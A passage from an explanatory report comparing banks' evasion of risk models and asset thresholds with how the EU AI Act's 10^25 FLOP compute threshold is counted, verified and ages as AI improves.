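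From 2008 to 2012, the adopting banks estimated an average default rate of 1.8% for loans under internal models and 2.6% for their other loans, but the loans under internal models defaulted more often. The understatement was worst among the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default within a year, and 0.53% did. Capital requirements under the Basel formula are most sensitive to the estimate for these loans, so a small cut in the estimate greatly reduces the capital required. Banks needed €1.90 of capital for each €100 of unsecured lending in this group, but actual default rates implied €6.10. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised total requirements on the unsecured part of the loans under internal models by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

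The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud. The bias came mainly from new loans. Banks did not cut their risk estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. An innocent explanation is that companies borrow from whichever bank judges them most favourably, so each bank attracts the customers whose risk its model underestimates. However, the banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under internal models and 7.9% on the others, which suggests that they knew the first group was riskier. This evidence is weaker than the evidence that the banks' estimates were too low, because the researchers had to infer the interest rates from other records and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

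Another possible explanation is that supervisors approved models and then made it hard for banks to correct them. If so, giving banks more discretion should have helped them correct the models. But loans under the version of the rules that gave banks the most discretion had higher losses despite having lower risk weights, which determine the capital requirement. The researchers lacked the data for a conclusive statistical test of this difference.

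US banks show a similar pattern. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the risk estimates that 15 banks reported to supervisors between 2010 and 2013 for borrowers whose large loans they shared. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same borrowers. The gap between a low-capital and a high-capital bank was as large as one percentage point, and the median estimate was only 0.7%. A gap that size could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan, and so the capital it requires, by about a third.

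A bold bank might hold little capital and also be sincerely optimistic about its borrowers. To account for such lasting differences between banks, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and the link between low capital and low estimates of risk remained. The link was strongest for privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know least. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well. Some banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, so they had less incentive to report low figures.

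Banks' risk estimates often differ for honest reasons. Federal Reserve economists who compared nine banks found that the banks' default estimates for shared loans differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces the differences to credit models as well as to incentives and private information. A supervisor therefore learns little when two banks rate one borrower differently, but has much more reason to suspect a bank that gives low estimates for hundreds of borrowers whenever it is short of capital.

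### Under-reported trading risk

Banks use value at risk, the measure at the centre of the London Whale case, to calculate the capital for their trading portfolios. Supervisors check a bank's figures by counting exceptions, the days on which the bank loses more than its stated value at risk. At 99% confidence, an accurate model should produce about one exception in 100 trading days, or 0.63 a quarter.

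*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from large US, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The average of 0.54 exceptions a quarter looks acceptable, but it rose to 1.52 during the 2007–2009 crisis. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Greater risk-taking alone would not explain this, because an accurate model would report a higher value at risk to match, leaving the expected number of exceptions unchanged.

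Begley and colleagues used a feature of the penalty system to address the possibility that weak banks' models might just have happened to get worse at the wrong moment. A bank's capital requirement is its ten-day value at risk multiplied by at least 3. The multiplier is 3 for a bank with four or fewer exceptions in the past year, then rises in steps to 4 at ten. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring extra scrutiny and compliance costs. A bank that already has five has incurred many of those costs. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it, although the quality of their models is unlikely to change so sharply at that point.

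The penalty is also small compared with what a bank can save. With a multiplier of three, a bank whose true ten-day value at risk is $100 million needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million and saves $60 million immediately. Too many exceptions will raise its multiplier, but its requirement exceeds $300 million only if the multiplier passes 3.75. Even then, the penalty comes later, when the bank may find it easier to raise money. This comparison leaves out the burden of closer supervision, but it helps explain why a bank short of capital might underreport its risk.

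The three studies cover different countries and assets and use different methods, but each finds that banks understate risk more where they gain more from doing so. This is strong evidence that incentives distort reported risk, though it does not show how much of the distortion was deliberate.

### Staying below an asset threshold

The Dodd–Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, imposed extra duties on banks above certain sizes. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets faced examinations by a new consumer protection agency, a cap that roughly halved the fees they earned on debit card payments, and annual stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined economic slump. Banks with more than $50 billion also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to plan for their own orderly closure.

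If banks avoid crossing a threshold, an unusual number will cluster just below it, which economists call bunching. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, examined banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets. The share of quarterly observations below $10 billion rose from 48% in roughly the five years before the Dodd-Frank Act to 77% in the five years after it. Slightly smaller and slightly larger banks showed no similar shift. The share of banks just under the line that crossed it and stayed above for a year fell from about 15% to 7%.

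*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found banks bunching just below both $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. It found no bunching before the Dodd-Frank Act, and none at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no special rules applied. The paper estimated the cost of the rules from the amount of bunching, assuming that a bank will give up growth only if growing would cost it more. By this estimate, the rules at $10 billion were equivalent to a 0.41% tax on profits, and those at $50 billion added 0.11%. A bank with $50 billion in assets would make about $800 million a year, so the combined 0.52% would cost it about $4.2 million a year.

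Alvero and colleagues estimate that the rules cost banks the equivalent of a half-percent tax on profits. That is much less than banks had estimated in surveys, and the researchers suspect that the banks exaggerated to win lighter rules. But the researchers' own figure may be too low. Liberty Street Economics cites an estimate by Fed economists that the cap on card fees alone cost banks with more than $10 billion in assets a combined total of about $10 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with a half-percent tax.

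Bunching is avoidance, but it is less troubling than an understated default estimate. A bank that stops at $9.9 billion really is smaller than it would otherwise have been, so the threshold has reduced the danger if size is part of it. The drawback is less lending. In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their loans more slowly. Alvero and colleagues estimated a modest indirect cost, equivalent to a 0.02% tax on the output of companies that depend on banks.

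### The 2018–2019 changes and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018 Congress raised the minimum size for the stricter standards from $50 billion to $100 billion. The agencies put the change into effect the following year by replacing the single class of large banks with four categories, according to Davis Polk's *Final Tailoring Rules for U.S. Banking Organizations* (2019). The categories are separated mainly by lines at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, and the strictest is for US banks of global importance.

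The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring* (2026) found that bunching followed the line after the change. Bunching below $50 billion decreased, and banks crossed that level about twice as often. A new cluster appeared below $100 billion and a fainter one below $250 billion, though the evidence at these upper lines is thinner because few banks are that large. Five banks still grew past $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it.

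Silicon Valley Bank had roughly $200 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, which put it in the lightest of the four categories. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew their money when they learned of the losses. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed the failure and faulted the bank's risk management. It also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew and had not done enough about those they found.

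The review also found that the looser rules and a change in supervisory attitudes contributed to the bank's failure. RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) cites the review's conclusion that the higher requirements that would otherwise have applied "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

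Several critics disputed this part of the account. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the conclusions about weakened supervision the most interesting in the review but also the most vague. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* blamed inflation and the Fed's own tightening of financial conditions, not the 2018 reform. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners already had considerable powers and needed to direct them at core financial risks, so tougher supervision or more rules would not be enough.

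The most specific objection draws on a separate report by the Fed's inspector general. According to Davis Polk, the inspector general criticized the supervisory staff more harshly and did not blame the new tiers for weaker supervision, except while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Davis Polk advises large banks, which benefit from lighter tiers, but the exception it reports is fairly credible because it is awkward for those clients.

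The new tiers can be faulted for delaying stricter standards, which the old $50 billion line would have imposed while the bank was growing quickly. But the evidence does not establish that the old rules would have saved the bank. Rising interest rates are an ordinary banking risk, and supervisors could have acted on it whatever the bank's size.

Silicon Valley Bank grew through the supervisory tiers, and Congress had raised the first threshold. Its case is better evidence of under-inclusion, and of how easily supervision can lag behind a fast-growing company, than of avoidance like that of a bank that stops growing at $9.9 billion.

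### Goodhart's boundary problem

The British economist Charles Goodhart gave a general explanation for much of this behaviour in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008). He argued that regulation with a real effect puts regulated firms at a disadvantage compared with those just outside, so business moves to the unregulated side. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, which reprints his argument, explains that effective regulation often lowers a firm's profits and return on capital. If a rule adds $2 to a bank's cost of making a loan, an unregulated lender with otherwise equal costs can charge $1 less than the bank and still earn more.

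The boundary problem concerns where lending goes, which makes it different from Goodhart's law, the better-known idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The German default estimates illustrate Goodhart's law, because they became less accurate once they determined banks' capital requirements.

Goodhart's argument implies that stricter rules will push more business across the boundary, and that removing a rule will bring some of it back. Banks' behavior around asset thresholds fits this quite well, since they clustered below $50 billion while that threshold was in force and grew past it more often after it was removed. The weaker clustering at $250 billion also fits, because crossing that line mostly tightens existing duties, while crossing $100 billion adds new ones.

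But bunching shows only that banks held back, not who made the loans they gave up. The Congressional Research Service's *The $50 Billion Threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act* raised the possibility that risky activities would move to less regulated "shadow banks", which would make the financial system more dangerous. In simulations by Alvero and colleagues, the largest and most heavily regulated banks instead gained market share, because medium-sized banks held back and fewer small banks opened. Their model has no separate shadow banking sector, so it cannot rule out a shift to shadow banks.

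In Germany, lending moved towards the lighter of two sets of capital rules but stayed inside the regulated sector. The large banks were under the lighter rules. Banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. At the adopting banks, loans under the new approach grew about 8% more than their other loans. A supervisor who watched only for business leaving the banks would have missed this shift.

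Silicon Valley Bank is a poor test of whether business moves to the less supervised side of a line, because the Fed's review does not suggest that customers chose the bank for its lighter supervision. The line between models and other tools is a more natural test, since a bank can move a model to the unregulated side by relabelling it as a tool, without changing how it is used. However, there is too little evidence to measure how often banks do this. The 2026 US guidance may also have weakened the incentive to relabel, because departing from the guidance does not in itself bring criticism.

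*Border Problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) adds a second boundary, between countries with different rules. A supervisor can extend a rule to similar firms at home, but needs other governments to cooperate if the business moves abroad.

### What supervisors have tried

Supervisors can respond by banning a particular form of avoidance. Germany required each bank to define its loan portfolios in advance, prohibited it from moving individual loans in or out, and gave it about five years to bring nearly all of the portfolios under internal models. These rules were meant to stop banks from moving only the loans that would look less risky under those models. They probably did, since Behn and colleagues found little sign that banks had selected favourable portfolios to move first. But banks instead understated the risk of new loans, which the rules did not prevent.

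A general anti-avoidance clause would let a supervisor disregard any arrangement whose main purpose was to escape a rule. It could cover unforeseen tactics. However, the supervisor would have to prove the purpose, and a bank that splits a model can nearly always give a technical reason for doing so. None of the studies above tested such a clause.

Supervisors can make some avoidance harder by measuring size better, without investigating banks' motives. Under Dodd–Frank, banks had to run stress tests once their assets had exceeded $10 billion for four quarters in a row. A bank with $10.4 billion for three quarters and $9.9 billion in the fourth would have escaped this requirement, but a rule based on its average for the year, almost $10.3 billion, would have covered it.

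Supervisors can also compare banks with one another. In 2009 US agencies began collecting the largest banks' risk estimates for shared loans to benchmark them. Plosser and Santos found the bias in these data, so collecting the estimates had not eliminated it by 2013. Outside information seems to help. The US bias was concentrated among privately held borrowers, and Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk less for the few German companies with an external credit rating, which supervisors could compare with the bank's own figure.

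Plosser and Santos warn that banks whose estimates are compared may report what they expect the others to report. If ten banks all put a borrower's default risk at 0.3% when it is really 0.6%, benchmarking will not reveal the error. Supervisors also need to compare estimates with actual defaults, preferably across many models at once. German supervisors assessed models one at a time, which left them with less data for detecting a consistent bias.

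A floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. Under the final version of Basel III, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If the floor applied to each loan separately, a bank would need at least €5.80 of capital for an unsecured €100 company loan, compared with €8 under the standard method. That is close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied for the safest-looking German loans, and about three times the €1.90 that the banks' estimates produced.

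The floor would also require €5.80 for a loan that really was safe enough to need only €1.90. Where the floor applies, a bank has less reason to prefer safe borrowers. The first Basel standard had the same fault, which internal models were supposed to correct. Behn and colleagues support limits of this kind, but their data end in 2012, so their study gives a reason for the floor but doesn't show that it works.

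Smaller steps between tiers reduce a bank's reward for staying below any one threshold. US banking law has many such steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* lists thresholds at $500 million, $1 billion, $3 billion and $5 billion, all well below the level where the large-bank rules begin. The Cleveland Fed results suggest that smaller steps reduce bunching but do not end it. Smaller steps also give banks more thresholds to plan around.

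Finally, a supervisor can be given the power to move a firm that falls outside the usual criteria into a stricter class. Dodd–Frank provided for the Federal Reserve to regulate financial companies that are not banks but whose failure could endanger the whole system. This is the most direct answer to the boundary problem, because the rules can still apply when business moves outside the banks. But in *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, a report for Congress, Labonte calls this part of the regime "effectively defunct". A company deciding whether to stay outside the banking rules therefore has little reason to worry about this power.

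The 2019 bank categories rely less on officials' willingness to act. They depend on a bank's short-term wholesale funding, international activity and off-balance-sheet commitments as well as its total assets, so a bank can enter a stricter category without crossing the next asset threshold. Total assets are still the main factor for most banks.

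## How training compute is counted and where the EU line sits

The EU's AI Act uses training compute much as US bank rules use total assets. The Act's threshold for systemic-risk models is 10^25 FLOP. The developer estimates a model's training compute, either from the model's size and training data or from the chips used to train it.

### Estimating from size and data

A language model is mostly a very large set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token of text. For such models the standard estimate is:

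training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU line and well below the 10^26 threshold in US state laws.

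Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and *UberWeb* (2026) counts only those active parameters. If such a model has 1 trillion parameters, activates 50 billion per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6×10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU line. A developer that mistakenly counted all the parameters would get 1.2×10^26 FLOP, twenty times as much.

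### Estimating from the chips

The other method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the average share of that peak they achieved. Chips never sustain their peak speed for long because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that covers the whole model family, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B version. The chips were H100s, and NVIDIA, which makes them, gives their peak as 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format. At full speed they would have performed about 1.1×10^26 operations in that time. The result depends on the utilisation figure:

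| Method for Llama 3.1 405B | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8×10^25 |
| NVIDIA's count of operations per 8,192 tokens, scaled up | 4.1×10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 35% utilisation | 3.8×10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | 4.4×10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 50% utilisation | 5.5×10^25 |

NVIDIA's count is about 9% above the simple formula, probably because it includes the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which the formula leaves out. Chip-hours can also include work that the formula misses, such as training that crashed and had to be rerun. All five estimates put Llama on the same side of both lines, so the choice of method doesn't matter here.

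The choice of counting method can matter for small models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include eight unnamed examples, one of which is a language model with 1 billion parameters. The Commission estimates its training compute at 6.5×10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 chip-hours and an assumed 50% utilisation. For that total, the formula that uses parameters and training tokens implies about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other model on the list. Either the chips were far less busy than the Commission assumed or they were also doing something else. *UberWeb* uses the formula for another model of this size, Llama-3.2-1B, and gets 5.4×10^22 FLOP. The Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP falls between the two estimates.

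The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly reports 9×10^24 FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.17×10^25, which is over the line. This margin is small compared with the growth in training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) found was about fourfold a year. At that rate, 30% is a little over two months' growth.

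### Articles 51 and 52, step by step

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as systemic-risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. High training compute only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, which can be disproved. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, shows the presumption still applying above 10^25 FLOP, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update.

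Article 52 sets out the procedure, and the Commission's guidelines fill in the details:

1. The provider estimates the model's total training compute before the main training run begins.
2. If the estimate is above the line, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider keeps track of the total in case later training takes it over.
3. The notification gives the compute figure to two significant digits and explains how the provider arrived at it.
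4. The provider may attach arguments that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.
5. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. Until it accepts them, the provider has to meet all the duties of the class.

A provider's most promising argument is that its model will be much less capable than the leading models. Notification often comes before training has finished, so the provider may have to rely on forecast test scores. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so a company that trains an unremarkable model with 2×10^25 FLOP has a better case the further the leading models have advanced. The company can't argue that its safeguards make a powerful model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. This is sensible, since a developer could otherwise avoid oversight by promising to take the measures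 it requires.

After a successful rebuttal, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model and fine the company, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page and the guidelines.

A model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP, below the EU line, would still meet Article 51's basic test if it matched the best models. But at present only the compute figures trigger the duty to notify, so the Commission would have to find out about the model some other way.

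### Which computation counts

The 10^25 line applies to cumulative compute, and the Commission's general rule is to include everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its examples draw some fine distinctions:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Fine-tuning and other later training by the same provider | Research that only taught the staff something |
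| Generating private synthetic data, including what the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Training a larger "parent" model that this one learns to imitate |

Leaving out tests is a good choice, since a developer would otherwise move closer to the line by checking its model more carefully. The treatment of synthetic data (training material produced by another model) is harder to defend. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3×10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are the best of 5 trillion that a 400-billion-parameter model wrote for the company. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating all 5 trillion adds 4×10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.03×10^25, just over the line of 10^25.

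If the company had published all the synthetic text, it could have left out the 4×10^24 FLOP used to generate it and stayed well below the line with the same model. The Commission excludes public data because a provider may be unable to tell which of it is synthetic, but a company knows which text it generated. Publishing would give the data to competitors, though, which probably makes this route less appealing. The exclusion for parent models helps a developer more, because the developer can leave out a training run several times larger than the one it reports.

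Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, describe that run, and later training usually added only about 1% to the total, or 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Companies also fine-tune the same model many times, and it would be tedious to recount compute for each version. But they acknowledge that improvements after the main run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Their rule is simpler than the EU's, but it would work less well if developers shifted more of their computing into later training. It would count only half the compute of a model that used equal amounts in the main run and in later training.

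The count also includes any training the same provider does after release, because the Commission treats it as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model released at 9×10^24 FLOP therefore crosses the line if its developer adds another 2×10^24. Changes made by another company fall under the one-third rule instead.

### The lower line at 10^23

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only to models that meet a vaguer definition, which requires them to display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. Because many small developers have to apply this test, the Commission added an indicative criterion. A model meets it if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. For this criterion, developers count only the compute that directly updated the model's parameters.

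The Commission set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP because the Act's preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters, and training a model of that size on a lot of data typically takes that much compute. Its consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that it did not want to cover the sort of models that academics and non-profit groups had built purely for research, which included some of its reference models.

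Training compute depends on both model size and the amount of training data, so a smaller model can use more of it than a larger one. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5×10^22 FLOP, below the EU line. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3×10^23 FLOP, above the line.

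The compute threshold is only a guide to whether a model meets the definition. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the definition because it generates none of the listed kinds of output. A speech transcriber trained with the same amount meets the criterion but falls outside the definition because it does only one thing. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can fall within it. The Commission thus gives developers a number for ordinary cases and uses its judgement for unusual ones, whereas the US bank agencies set no number for "complex".

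### The American lines of 2023

The best-known early compute rule was US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their security measures and safety test results. Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024 that no developer had officially reported a model that large. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

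It also had a line at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a single line would have missed nearly all of them. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether even the lower line made sense, because data quality matters more for these tools and because so many laboratories can afford the compute that a regulator might struggle to oversee them all.

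### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available first filter for general-purpose models, mainly because it has several practical advantages and some connection to risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to make the model more capable and so able to do more harm. Each of these steps holds only loosely, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

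The practical advantages of using training compute are easier to establish. A developer can calculate the figure easily and knows it roughly before training starts, because it has to reserve chips in advance. A regulator can therefore ask the developer to protect the model from theft while it is still in training.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test result. A developer could coach a model to do badly on a particular test without making it much less useful, but training the same design with half the compute produces a worse model. This argument is strong for the compute a developer uses but weaker for the compute it has to count, since a company can lower that figure by publishing its synthetic data or by training a small model to imitate a large one.

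Finally, a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip rental alone costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These figures look low. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, which would have cost about $56 million at their price of $1.80 an hour. Their estimate implies roughly half that, about $27 million, for Llama's 3.8×10^25 operations. The higher cost makes small companies even less likely to reach the threshold, at least until chips get cheaper.

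Heim and Koessler conclude that the duties a rule imposes should depend on how well its proxy indicates risk. In their view, compute is good enough to decide who must notify a regulator and test a model, but more precise evidence should decide which safeguards the developer needs. The EU partly follows this approach. It uses the same compute-based presumption to trigger notification, testing, and duties to reduce risk and secure the model, but it lets the provider rebut that presumption. Heim and Koessler wanted the EU's codes of practice to vary the safeguards with the test results.

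### Nobody independently checks the figure

Heim and Koessler also list outside verification among compute's advantages, since a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used without seeing the model. But Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the EU, US and UK approaches had an independent technical way to check whether reported compute was accurate or whether developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

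Some tools for checking training compute already exist. Cloud companies keep billing records of chip-hours, which Ansari considers usable now, but these records don't cover a developer's own data centres or combine work spread across several suppliers. Software that classifies computing jobs from their power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A tamper-resistant meter on the chip would be more convincing. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that getting it into enough chips would take another four years.

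The Commission can check developers' figures without waiting for such a meter. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, as it explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It could ask for a developer's chip-hours and token count and see whether the two methods of counting compute agree. For Llama, the published figures agree closely enough that an outsider would notice if Meta had reported a quarter of the true total. This comparison would catch a careless error or a crude lie in one of the figures, but it would be much less useful against a developer that left a whole training run out of both.

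### Closer to an asset threshold than to a definition

The 10^25 line resembles the $10 billion and $50 billion asset thresholds in banking. It is based on scale, a company can anticipate crossing it, and crossing it adds duties for a model that is already in scope. The bank agencies' definition of a model determines what is in scope in the first place, and its nearest counterpart in the AI Act is the phrase "significant generality".

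The resemblance gives some reason to expect AI developers to bunch below the line, if the duties are burdensome enough. A developer that stops at 9.9×10^24 FLOP by training less ends up with a weaker model, but choosing what to count would let it reach the same figure without weakening the model.

The AI rule has two advantages over asset thresholds for banks. A bank can sell assets to get back under a threshold, but a model's cumulative compute never falls. The AI Act also lets regulators exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

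Banks' figures are much easier to check, however. Auditors and examiners go through a bank's balance sheet, and economists could detect bunching only because banks below the thresholds reported their assets too. AI providers send the Commission a compute figure when they expect to cross 10^25 FLOP. If several models were trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, the AI Office might not know unless it asked their developers.

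## What happens to a fixed compute threshold as AI improves

As developers spend more on training, a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers more models, including more that don't need heightened oversight. Developers also find better algorithms, which let models below the threshold do things that once took far more compute, so the threshold misses more models that should face that oversight.

### Bigger budgets and better algorithms

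The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts that year's largest training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5×10^25 FLOP. By November 2026, leading models took roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The threshold has gone from a fifth of the compute used in the largest run to about a hundredth of what leading models use.

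Over the same period, developers have improved their data, their training methods and the design of their models, so they need less compute to reach a given level of performance. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Its rate is uncertain and probably differs between abilities. The table uses an assumed rate, with the compute needed falling by two-thirds each year.

| Year | Compute needed to match a 10^25 model from 2023 (FLOP) | Compute a 2023 developer would have needed to match that year's 10^25 model (FLOP) |
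|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | 3×10^25 |
| 2025 | 1.1×10^24 | 9×10^25 |
| 2026 | 3.7×10^23 | 2.7×10^26 |
| 2028 | 4.1×10^22 | 2.4×10^27 |

At that rate, a 2026 model just under the EU threshold would be as capable as a 2023 model trained with more than five times Gemini Ultra's compute. Even if the compute needed for a given capability only halved each year, the 2026 model would match a 2023 model trained with about 8×10^25 FLOP, which is still more than Gemini Ultra used. The threshold would therefore exclude some models more capable than anything on the market when legislators chose it.

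Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on which danger it is most concerned about. The newest models may have abilities that nobody has studied, and a regulator concerned mainly with those should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. But a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous even if many other models are more capable. A regulator concerned with a fixed ability like that should lower the threshold as algorithms improve, at least until defences catch up.

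The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so it leans towards covering the newest ones. The US state laws define catastrophic harm in fixed numbers of deaths and dollars, which suits a threshold that falls over time. But the Act and the state laws all use a fixed compute threshold, which neither keeps pace with the newest models nor falls over time.

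### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models developers will have released above each compute threshold by the end of 2028. They started from the total compute that companies use for AI, which one forecast showed growing 3.4-fold a year and past data on training implied was growing 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced a median of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 30–40% of this compute would go into training released models, and that it would be divided among large and small models in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023.

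| Line | Models in April 2025 | Forecast (90% interval) | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 103–306 in total by the end of 2028 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45–148 in total by the end of 2028 | 81 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Not given | 6–35 new models a year | 14–16 a year |

The April 2025 counts come from the research group Epoch AI and cover publicly available models. A year later, Bertuzzi reported that tens more models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. That fits the forecast that the number of new models above each fixed threshold will grow every year.

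The forecast also suggests that raising the EU threshold tenfold would hold down the number of models above it only temporarily. The median count for 2028 would fall from 165 to 81, which is still well over twice the number above the existing threshold in April 2025.

These are not forecasts of the EU's caseload. The Act doesn't apply to models not offered in Europe, and it may not cover image and video generators. But Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models that leaves out many lesser ones, and they did not count models that other companies had modified. The wide intervals fairly reflect how little anyone knows about budgets several years ahead.

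Still, that is a lot of models for a small regulator. If the EU unit kept the 36 staff that Stan reported and had to oversee all 165 models, each person would be responsible for four or five. With 15 new models a year, the unit could assign two people to each, but it would also have to keep overseeing the older ones.

### Lines that adjust themselves

A relative threshold covers every model within some distance of the largest training run. The number of models it covers is easier to forecast than the number above a fixed threshold, because it depends on how compute is divided among models rather than on the total. Suppose that all the models released in a year take 100 units of compute, and the largest takes 30. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. At that share, models in this range would take 90 units, leaving 60 for those other than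 the largest. If these average 6 units each, there are ten of them, and a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run covers 11 models. If every developer then quadruples its compute, the threshold also quadruples and still covers 11.

However, a threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run can release a model from oversight even though the model has not changed. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of one tenth would cover a model trained with 5×10^26. If another company then completed a run of 2×10^28, the threshold would rise to 2×10^27 and the older model would no longer be covered. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping a model in scope once it has entered. They would still have to find out the size of the largest run, which a company may not want to publish, and developers would find it harder to predict whether a planned model will be covered.

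A relative threshold also doesn't account for better algorithms. A 2024 version of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, tried to do so. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as models trained with less compute that their developers expected to match what a 10^26 FLOP model could do in 2024. The second criterion fixes the level of capability and lets the compute figure fall as algorithms improve.

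That is a good idea in principle, but the bill's benchmark was awkward. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP by July 2024, so companies would have had to compare their models with one that might not exist. A clause that named an existing model and a set of tests would be easier to apply, though developers and regulators would need to replace the tests once most models passed them.

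### Reasoning training and computation at the time of use

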